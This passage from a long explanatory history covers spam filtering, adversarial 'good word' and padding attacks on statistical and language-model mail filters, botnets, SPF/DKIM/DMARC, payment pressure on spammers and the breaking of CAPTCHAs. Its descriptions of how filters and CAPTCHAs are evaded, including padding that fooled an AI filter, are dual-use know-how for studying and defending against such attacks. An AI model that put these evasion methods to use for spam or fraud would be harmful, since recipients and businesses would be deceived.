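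The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. But a message that contains "free" is also more likely to contain "prize", so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice and its probabilities are too extreme. They can still be good enough for sorting mail.

Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then ran it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories of little importance to the user. In another test, on 251 messages, a filter that used only words caught 94.3% of the junk. Adding typical phrases and facts such as the type of sender's address and the time of day raised this to 98.3%, and the filter blocked no legitimate mail.

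Graham's filter used more of each message, including the formatting codes and the headers, which record the sender and the route. The code for bright red was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic word. The filter scored each message using only the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either spam or legitimate mail. To reduce false positives, it counted every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice. With collections of about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

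With zero errors in 4,000 legitimate messages, the true error rate could still be about 0.07%, and errors did turn up later. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) reported that an improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in one month. In total it had blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate emails (0.06%), not counting several messages he found hard to classify. He didn't trust that figure, partly because the sample was so small. All these results come from one programmer's mailbox, which was full of words that spammers never used. Spammers had also not yet seriously tried to fool statistical filters, so the test used spam that was barely adapting to them.

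### Misspellings, pictures and innocent words

Spammers soon tried harder to get past the filters. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, on tricks ranging from "V i a g r a" to elaborate uses of HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. Misspelling works much better against a fixed list than against a filter that learns. Once users have reported a few messages containing "V1agra", that spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because legitimate messages hardly ever contain it. But the filter has no data on a new spelling, so each one gains the spammer some time.

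By 2006 spammers were also putting the sales pitch in an image and randomly varying the rest of the message. This left little for a text-only filter to score, though it could still use the headers and links. Defenders could add software that recognised words in images, but this required more computing for every message.

Spammers can exploit the formula by adding innocent words. If "meeting" and "attached" are each five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, adding both to the message above lowers the odds that it is spam from 96 to 3.84, or a probability of about 79%. Even Graham's filter would deliver the message.

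Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers, then tested both on 10,000 later messages sent to different users. The maximum entropy filter, which adjusts the weights of all the words together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible, missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

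A spammer without access to the filter can only guess which words to add to a message. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Common English words helped, but in most cases the spammer needed more than 1,000. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better.

A spammer with an account behind the filter can test words against it. This is an early version of the adaptive attacks that researchers now use on language-model defences. The spammer starts with a message that the filter delivers and changes it one word at a time until the filter only just classifies it as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to that message one by one, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words. The table shows how many words it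 took to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The more accurate filter gave some words very large weights, which made it much easier to beat for a spammer who could test it. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to resistance to attack. Real filters may have been weaker than these, because Lowd and Meek let theirs block 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that was mislabelled, and found that filters set to block only 5% were more vulnerable.

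Lowd and Meek also considered defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer could take real paragraphs from the web that contained them. It could give random wrong answers, but the spammer could send more tests and average the results. Only retraining worked. Before retraining, the strongest word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99.9% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, each filter blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But Lowd and Meek didn't let the spammer search for new words against the retrained filters. Their result shows that a filter can recover from an attack it has seen, but not whether it can recover faster than spammers find the next one. They wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that it could.

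### A game that never settles

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this back-and-forth as a game in which both sides can lose points. The filter loses a little when it delivers spam and much more when it blocks legitimate mail. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and, in the simplest version, loses one point for each word added, so the spammer gives up when a disguise would need more than 20 words. Real spammers face the same limit, since they gain nothing from a message so diluted that it no longer sells anything.

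The spammer moves first, by finding the cheapest set of changes that gets each message delivered. The filter then works backwards. For a message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would change into x′

A message that barely passes because of a few very innocent words now looks suspicious, since disguised spam would look just like it.

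Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. The filter that allowed for this disguise missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. In a harder version, where the spammer replaced words with synonyms, that filter missed 164 and blocked one legitimate message, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

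These results overstate how well the filter would do in practice because they assume it has exact information about the spammer's costs and strategy, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. The later rounds of the game are more informative. The two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Once spammers used a good word heavily, it became a sign of spam, so they dropped it, and eventually it became a good word again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, but in every round the filter designed to anticipate the spammer did better than the ordinary one. An arms race can therefore continue forever without the defender's performance declining over time.

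### Gates's prediction

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, the plan relied mainly on tests and payments for senders rather than on reading messages. Senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could manage, or their computers might have to do a calculation that took little computing power for one email but a lot for a million. Gates's favourite idea was a payment that strangers would forfeit if the recipient didn't want their message.

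Spam made up about 60% of email at the time, according to Datamation. When the two years were up, a security executive said in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* that anyone could disprove the prediction by looking in an inbox. The problem then got worse, at least by volume, and Microsoft itself later put spam at 97% of all email, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

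But that figure measures what spammers sent, and users care about what they see. When Gates's prediction fell due, Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft’s Spam Solution Promise* reported that spam still used huge amounts of bandwidth and storage, but that good filters had greatly reduced its effect on many people's daily lives. Gates had promised to eliminate spam, but people with good filters got something closer to what a Microsoft spokesman had predicted to Datamation in 2004, a fall to "a very manageable level".

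### Why filters kept improving

Recipients give filters a steady supply of new examples. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that every deletion would also train the filter. Large email providers collect such reports from all their users, so the first people to receive a new kind of spam can help protect everyone else. In 2024 Google added a language model to Gmail's spam filter. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before, and by itself blocks 20% more spam. Learning from missed spam does little harm because most spam, unlike a virus, wastes only a moment of its first recipients' time.

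Spammers can try to corrupt this learning. If users report spam padded with ordinary words, the filter may start to treat those words as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which this happened, and the filter blocked more legitimate mail as a result. One remedy the experimenters proposed was to ignore common words, since an attacker can guess these most easily.

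Filters also benefit if spammers can't test their messages in private. Graham noted that a company called Assurance Systems already offered to run a customer's mail through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, and report whether it would get through. Malware sellers later bought the same kind of help from crypting services. Graham's answer was to give each user a filter trained on that user's own mail. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for getting mail past Graham's filter, and a spammer couldn't know which words worked for anyone else. Tuning a message against a copy of one filter would therefore help little against the others. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) likewise argued that the variety of filters made a single attack less likely to work everywhere.

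Shared filters at large providers give up some of this variety, and a message that beats one can reach millions of people. A spammer can open an account and test messages there, but the provider sees every test, can block the accounts and addresses that send them, and can change the filter without telling anyone. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Spammers therefore have the most to gain from testing against large providers, which also have the most data for defending against them.

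Evading filters also makes spam less effective at selling. Graham expected filters to push spammers towards messages like "thought you should check out the following", followed by a link. Such messages are hard to block, but few people would click the link. Graham estimated that spam already got at most 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 for a mailed catalogue, and was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. Any further drop in responses would put some spammers out of business. Defenders have also targeted the senders, through authentication, takedowns and pressure on payments.

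### Gmail's filter and spam written by language models

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. In September 2025, Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* repeated the 99.9% figure for phishing and malware. The figure is Google's own and doesn't measure how much legitimate mail ends up in the spam folder.

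Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, reported that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, which is easy to confuse with blocking 99.9% of spam but is a different figure. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google employee saying that 50 to 70% of the messages Gmail receives are spam. If the share is 60%, then out of every 1,000 messages, a filter that blocks 99.9% of spam lets through 0.6 spam messages and 400 legitimate ones, so about 0.15% of the inbox is spam.

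False alarms are also less of a problem because spam is so common. If the same filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, it blocks about one legitimate message for every 1,500 spams. The imaginary classifier described earlier had the same false-positive rate, but most of its alarms were false because attacks were so rare.

Google (2023) also made it harder to hide words from spam filters by introducing RETVec, which turns text into the numbers that a filter's model works with. Older methods could miss a word if a spammer inserted invisible characters or swapped a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet. RETVec reads the characters themselves, and its training includes altered text, so a disguised word produces nearly the same numbers as the original. When Google added it to Gmail's spam classifier, the detection rate improved by 38% and the false-positive rate fell by 19.4%. A filter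 that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 38% more, so the first figure presumably describes one part of the system or the harder cases. It matters more that missed spam and false positives both fell, because only changing how strict the filter is would have reduced one and increased the other.

Language models now write much of the spam. The security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, AI was writing 51% of spam (Shein, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, 2025) and 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to get money out of a business (Hipolito, *Over half of spam emails now generated by AI, new study finds*, 2025). These shares are estimates because, as Barracuda acknowledges in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), it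 is not always easy to tell whether AI wrote an email. According to Columbia University's page on the study, attackers use the models to polish their writing and to produce many versions of the same message. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein that AI-written spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text.

Cidon may be right about large providers, but filters that rely mainly on wording are more vulnerable. A language model can replace all the telltale words in a pitch without making it less persuasive, which removes part of the obstacle that Graham was counting on. Good-word attacks also still work. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two small models from 2018 and 2019, missed every spam message when the attacker put well-chosen words at the beginning. In July 2026, *ИИ-фильтр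 почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, 2026) covered Barracuda's finding that padding a message with extra text, a trick from the 2000s, had fooled an AI mail filter.

The outlook for filters is worse with phishing than with advertising, because a fake invoice can look exactly like a real one and still deceive the recipient. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested eleven email filters in the third quarter of 2026 and found that many phishing messages now contain no obvious malware. They use an ordinary pretext, such as a bill or a subscription, and come from a plausible sender. The link may look harmless to an automated scanner, and the danger appears only after the recipient clicks it and passes through several redirects.

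## Pressure on spam senders and their income, 2003 to 2026

A spammer can rewrite every word of a message, but still needs computers to send it and, if the message advertises something, a bank to accept customers' payments. Defenders began to target these parts of the business as well as the text. The effect depended mainly on how quickly and cheaply spammers could replace what they lost.

### Blocking the sending computer

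When a computer connects to a mail server, the server receives the computer's numerical internet address before it receives the text of any message. An address blocklist is a shared list of addresses that have recently sent spam, and a server that uses one can refuse a message unread. Blocklist operators find spammers with spamtraps, which are mailboxes that nobody uses, so any mail sent to them is unsolicited.

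Blocklists made it hard to send spam from a few fixed addresses, so spammers moved to botnets, networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet called Storm and measured how well a blocklist covered its computers. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list during the study. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half. Of the computers that were never listed, more than three quarters never reported a successful delivery, so they had done little that would get them listed.

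The list didn't protect every mail domain, though. Some accepted as much mail from a computer after it was listed as before, presumably because they didn't use the list. Blocking an address can also block mail from uninfected computers that share it. One address on an academic network in North Carolina served 19 infected computers, and probably many healthy ones too.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

The reader of an email sees the name in the "From" line, not the sending computer's internet address, and email originally let senders put any name they liked there. Three standards now let the receiving server check that name using records that the owner of a domain publishes in DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names.

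Suppose a bank that owns the domain northbank.example emails a statement to a customer.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the computer that delivers the message. The bank publishes a list of addresses that may send its mail. The delivering computer gives a return address for undeliverable mail, here one at northbank.example, and the receiving server checks that the computer is on that domain's list.
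2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message itself. The bank's server signs it with a secret key, as a software publisher signs a program, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the bank's DNS records.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) compares the domain in the visible "From" line with the domains that passed the first two checks. At least one must match. The bank also publishes what it wants done with messages that fail, such as rejecting them or putting them in the spam folder.

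The third check matters because a forger can pass the first two. A criminal who owns parcel-deals.example can set up SPF and DKIM for that domain and still write the bank's address in the "From" line. The email security company Palisade points out that passing both checks doesn't prove that the visible domain matches the authenticated one.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real statement from the bank | Passes for northbank.example | Passes for northbank.example | Passes |
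| Forgery with the bank's address in the "From" line | Passes for parcel-deals.example | Passes for parcel-deals.example | Fails |
| Message from northbank-alerts.example, which a criminal owns | Passes for northbank-alerts.example | Passes for northbank-alerts.example | Passes |

When Gmail rejects a message like the one in the second row, it returns a notice that the "From" line "isn't aligned with either the authenticated SPF or DKIM organizational domain", according to Twilio, which sends email for other businesses. The standards confirm only which domain sent a message, and a criminal can own a domain, as the last row shows.

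Knowing the domain is still useful, because a mail provider can then keep a record of it, called sender reputation, which works much like the file reputation that Google built into Chrome. If recipients have often reported mail from a domain as spam, the provider can block the next message whatever it contains. An honest company keeps its good record when it changes servers. In 2010 a spammer could buy domain names in bulk for under a dollar each, so providers, like Chrome, also need to be wary of names they have never seen.

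### What a million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm mainly to find out whether anyone bought what it advertised. Storm's controllers sent instructions through a layer of infected computers, which passed them on to the computers sending the spam. The researchers ran eight computers in that layer and changed the links in some of the outgoing messages to lead to a copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. Visitors could fill a shopping basket there but got an error when they tried to check out, so nobody paid for anything. The experiment did not increase the amount of spam people received.

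Over 26 days in 2008, the botnet tried to send 347,590,389 of these pharmacy messages. The receiving servers accepted about 82.7 million, or 24%. The rest failed because of dead addresses, blocklists and other problems. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, which totalled $2,731.88. All but one of these were for "male-enhancement" products.

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages, and revenue of $7.86 per million. Online pharmacies of this kind usually paid whoever brought in the customer a commission of 40 to 50%. At 50%, the spammer would have earned $3.93 per million messages. Criminals who rented out botnets charged a little under $80 per million, so anyone paying that price would have lost about $76 on every million. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and that their main cost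 was the wages of two or three good programmers.

With margins this thin, a moderately better filter can sharply reduce a spammer's profit. If half as many messages get through, income falls from $3.93 to $1.96 per million messages sent, while the cost of sending stays the same. At a hypothetical cost of $1 per million, profit would fall by two thirds, from $2.93 to $0.96. At a hypothetical $2, a profit of $1.93 would become a small loss. If sending costs almost nothing, however, the spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as much. Kanich and colleagues thought that filters had led spammers to send more.

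The researchers also sent Storm's messages to their own test accounts at big providers. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail, so most of the 28 buyers probably used mail systems with weaker protection.

These figures come from a single botnet, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying them to other campaigns. There were also so few sales that chance alone could have made the number 20 or 40. But even at several times this rate of sales, a spammer paying the market price to send pharmacy spam would have lost money.

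Storm also sent messages to infect more computers, by getting people to download a program disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers swapped in a harmless program, which ran once for every 265,000 messages in one campaign and once for every 178,000 in another. These campaigns were therefore roughly 50 to 70 times as successful as the pharmacy one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because running a free program is easier than spending $100. Still, a deceptive message can work on anybody who believes it, not only on people who want a particular product.

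### Shutting down the senders

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected a large part of the spam industry at once by cutting off McColo, a hosting company in California. McColo housed the computers that controlled several of the largest botnets. Complaints to the company had achieved little, but both providers acted after the *Washington Post* showed them its findings about McColo. The infected computers kept running but no longer received commands.

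Spam in Google's business email network fell by 70%, according to *2008* (2009), Google's review of that year's spam. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other reported falls ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted only the spam that blocklists had let through.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found evidence for this in the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After the shutdown, the spam that blocklists caught there fell proportionately more than total spam did, because the McColo botnets had sent the kind that was easiest to stop. Before the shutdown, the provider had on some days rejected 900,000 messages to addresses that didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Customers with good filters would therefore have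 noticed less of a change than the headlines suggested.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover fully, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam grew by 1.2% a day in early 2009, the fastest rate in about a year, and suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less. By late March, spam again made up 94 to 95% of all email, a Google manager told SC Media.

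Later shutdowns achieved less. Spam volume recovered in under a month after defenders took down a provider called 3FN, and in two days after they took down another, Real Host, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Defenders then turned to the botnets and crippled several large ones, including Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. In the first quarter of 2010, spam volume was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but still 6% higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

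### Cutting off the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something that spammers couldn't replace so easily. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and traced the companies behind each one. They also bought products from many of the sellers and learned from the card issuer which bank had received the money.

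One of their examples shows how many businesses a single sale involved. A botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra, which linked to a domain registered by a Russian company and hosted on a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Most of these services were easy to replace. Criminals could buy control of a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10 and use them to host a site. Banks were harder to replace because few would handle such sales, and opening a new account took days or weeks. In 76 purchases with full payment records, the money went to only 13 banks. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each seller by how much spam advertised it, and estimated that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. The estimate assumes that every site belonging to a seller used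 the same bank, which their test purchases largely confirmed. It covers only medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, but these were among the products most often advertised by spam.

A year later, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) provided evidence of what happens when the banks stop cooperating. Visa had tightened its rules in 2011, and owners of well-known brands had started filing complaints. An investigator for a brand would buy a counterfeit product, find out which account had received the money, and report it to the card network. The seller's bank then had to act or risk a fine. The study tracked 40 groups of sellers by placing 676 orders over two years, and compared the results with the dates of the complaints.

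Nearly all the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to the seller's next orders after an account went out of use.

| Next orders | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next order went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Next order went through at another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

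Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the last row shows a weaker effect, and the results for software and medicines differed considerably. Software sellers failed to take any further payment in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. For pharmacies the figures were 4 of 32 with a complaint and 26 of 141 without, so complaints didn't make complete failure more likely there. The numbers are small, and some accounts without a complaint may have closed under other kinds of pressure.

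McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how thorough the campaigns were. A large software company had pursued every seller of pirated software and complained about each new account immediately, so banks stopped wanting such customers. One participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software). The campaign against pharmacies was less complete and their trade was more profitable, though one person in the trade complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

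Changing banks was expensive even for the sellers that survived. Banks held back part of a risky customer's income in case of refunds, and a seller that lost its account could lose that money too, often over a million dollars. The test purchase behind the complaint might have cost the investigator a few tens of dollars.

The sellers tried to identify the investigators. Some demanded a scan of the customer's driving licence, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders now went through. Some replaced "Viagra" with the drug's generic name to give the brand's owner less to complain about. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and one software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Bitcoin and PayPal were poor substitutes because customers were used to paying by card. The sellers could adapt, but most of these tricks lost them customers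 or put their next account at risk, which misspelling a word in an email did not.

McCoy and colleagues' study shows that defenders who choose a scarce resource and keep attacking it can force criminals to spend far more than the defenders do. The study counted orders and accounts, so it doesn't show how much spam disappeared from inboxes.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Many honest companies hadn't set up authentication, so a mail provider that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have blocked many messages its users wanted. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that Google would require authentication from anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders would also have to make unsubscribing easy and keep the share of their mail reported as spam below a limit.

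The rules took effect in February 2024. In April, according to the trade news site MediaPost, Google began rejecting a share of the mail that broke them, and Yahoo enforced an identical policy. Google tightened enforcement further from November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the first year of the rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer over 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, so it had a reason to welcome the result, but the figures are large enough to suggest that the rules changed how companies send email.

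These figures don't show that spam fell by 65%, because some of the missing messages were probably newsletters and receipts that now arrive with authentication, and spammers can authenticate their own domains. Even if all 265 billion had been spam, that would be about 730 million a day, roughly a twentieth of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages that Gmail was already blocking daily in 2023. The main benefit is indirect. Once nearly all legitimate bulk mail comes from verified domains, providers can reject the rest with few false positives, and a spammer who wants to send in bulk has to build a good reputation for a domain that providers can block.

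Bulk spam has not gone away. Its share of email is hard to measure because messages that a blocklist rejects on arrival may never be counted. The 2009 figure of 94 to 95% and a Google employee's later estimate of 50 to 70% for Gmail may not measure the same thing.

### Fraud aimed at one company

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year were almost $20.9 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), so business email compromise accounted for about 15%.

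The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint. A few very large thefts may have pulled the average up, and the figures leave out victims who never reported a fraud. These problems hardly affect the comparison with ordinary spam, because the gap is so wide. At $7.86 per million messages, Storm's owners would have had to send more than 15 billion pharmacy messages to bring in $123,000.

A criminal can therefore afford to prepare each attempt carefully. Suppose each one costs $1,000 in research and preparation, and one in 20 succeeds. The criminal then spends $20,000 for every $123,000 stolen. If a better filter halves the success rate, the cost rises to $40,000, and the fraud is still very profitable. The same improvement would have ruined the spammer who spent $2 per million messages. Language models also make the preparation cheaper. SecureWorld's *FBI* describes criminals who use them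 to imitate the writing style of a particular company's managers, and who also clone voices.

Most of the defences in this section work only against people who send many messages. A blocklist needs an address that has already sent spam, and a reputation system needs earlier messages from the same sender. A person who writes three emails to one accounts department gives them almost no data, and stays far below Gmail's threshold of 5,000 a day. DMARC usefully stops the criminal from using the supplier's exact domain, but not from registering a similar one or breaking into the supplier's real account. There is also no equivalent of the three banks, because the victim sends the money willingly and the criminal needs an account only until the transfer arrives, while a pharmacy had to keep taking card payments for months.

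Defenders could contain bulk spam without stopping people from sending it because spammers had to send millions of similar messages to make a sale, which gave filters plenty of examples and left little profit to absorb any new cost. These studies cannot separate the effects of text filters, blocklists and pressure on banks, because all three were in use at once. For targeted fraud, the more promising defence is to check the payment instead of the email. An employee who gets a request to change a supplier's bank details can phone the supplier on a number the company already has, which reaches the real supplier however convincing the email was.

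## CAPTCHAs, 1997 to 2026

Bill Gates's plan for ending spam included a puzzle that only a human could solve. Websites were already using such puzzles to stop programs from opening email accounts, posting comments and voting in polls by the thousand. The puzzles are called CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and in the classic version the user types the distorted letters shown in an image. Designers repeatedly replaced the puzzles as programs became able to solve them. But programs kept improving while human ability stayed the same, and by 2026 free software on a laptop could pass the most widely used CAPTCHA more than nine times out of ten.

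### A test that people pass and programs fail

The idea of a CAPTCHA goes back to a 1997 patent application, according to Wikipedia. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, credit the search engine AltaVista with the first practical system. They illustrate why websites wanted one with an online poll that the technology site Slashdot ran in November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with another. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Yahoo had a more serious problem, because bots were signing up for thousands of its free email accounts every minute and using them to send junk mail.

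Von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people can pass and current programs can't. Its design must be public, so the attacker knows everything except which random puzzle comes next. Nobody can prove that such a test is too hard for every program, because the human brain passes it, and on a mechanistic view the brain is a program too. Von Ahn and colleagues instead borrowed a weaker argument from cryptography, where people trust a code if breaking it requires solving a maths problem that experts consider hard. They set out to show that any program that could pass a particular CAPTCHA could also solve an AI problem that experts consider hard, such as reading distorted text.

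Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs "a win-win situation" because either the puzzle keeps bots out or somebody has solved a useful problem in AI. Only the first outcome helps the website. They acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually, but thought websites could switch to a new puzzle whenever a program solved the old one. A CAPTCHA only has to work until the user has answered it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

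A website can also widen a small gap between people and programs by setting several puzzles. If a program solves 10% of them and a person solves 90%, requiring two correct answers in a row cuts the program's success to 1% and the person's to 81%. With more puzzles and a few mistakes allowed, the website can push the program's success towards zero and the person's towards 100%. This works only if people are better at the puzzle than programs. If the program solves 85% and the person 81%, requiring two correct answers lets through 72% of programs and 66% of people, and adding more puzzles increases the program's relative advantage.

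### Distorted letters, 2003 to 2014

Yahoo's first CAPTCHA showed one distorted word from a dictionary of about 600. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), Mori and Malik presented a program that identified the word 92% of the time. On a harder puzzle, which asked for three words out of about seven in a cluttered image, it succeeded 33% of the time. They concluded that neither test could screen out bots any longer. A year later, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, Moy and colleagues raised the success rate on Yahoo's puzzle to 99%.

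Even a 33% success rate for bots is far too high, because a bot that fails can easily try again. Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, wanted people to pass more than 80% of the time and bots less than 0.01% of the time. They attacked six CAPTCHA designs by first locating each character and then recognising it.

| Puzzle | Characters located correctly | Each character then recognised | Whole puzzle solved |
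|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, from August 2004 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, earlier version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

The last column combines the other two. Register.com's puzzle had five characters, so the program's success rate was 0.954 × 0.871^5, or 47.8%. Recognition was easy throughout, and the two strongest designs made characters hard to separate. Google's letters often touched, and Ticketmaster drew lines across its words. Yahoo's redesign dropped dictionary words, which removed a clue that Mori and Malik had used, but this didn't help against an attack that used no dictionary.

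In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) then found that stronger distortion kept out people before it kept out programs. They showed single characters to 44 employees of a large software company and to a neural network trained on 90,000 examples. In one experiment they bent the strokes of each character by increasing amounts. People read the characters well up to level 40 and poorly from level 60, while the network's accuracy was still above 99.5% at level 60 and above 96% at level 80. The network did as well as people or better in all seven experiments, and its advantage was usually largest where the distortion was worst.

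The remaining option was to make characters harder to separate. Microsoft gave Hotmail a puzzle with extra arcs that a program could mistake for letters, but in 2008 Yan and El Ahmad published a way of separating the characters in Microsoft's and Yahoo's puzzles. In *Text-based captcha strengths and weaknesses* (2011), Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell tested 15 designs from popular websites, all with features meant to prevent separation, and found 13 of them vulnerable. They counted a design as broken if their program could solve 1% of its puzzles. The program solved 43% of eBay's and 25% of Wikipedia's, according to NBC News. Only Google's own puzzle and reCAPTCHA, Google's service for other websites, consistently resisted. The payment company Authorize.net, whose puzzles the program had solved 66% of the time, moved to reCAPTCHA, as did the news site Digg, Darknet reported.

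In 2011 Bursztein and colleagues recommended varying the length of the text and the size and style of the letters, but this advice was soon out of date. In 2014 Bursztein and others published a general method that separates and recognises characters in a single step, and the web page for the 2011 study now carries a warning that its guidelines are obsolete.

By then Google had a neural network that could read the company's own CAPTCHAs. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a network built to read house numbers in street photographs. The network also transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. This was the second half of the win-win. Von Ahn and colleagues had mainly hoped that attempts to break CAPTCHAs would advance AI, but here researchers advanced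 AI to make better maps and broke the CAPTCHA as a side effect.

### What a solved puzzle cost

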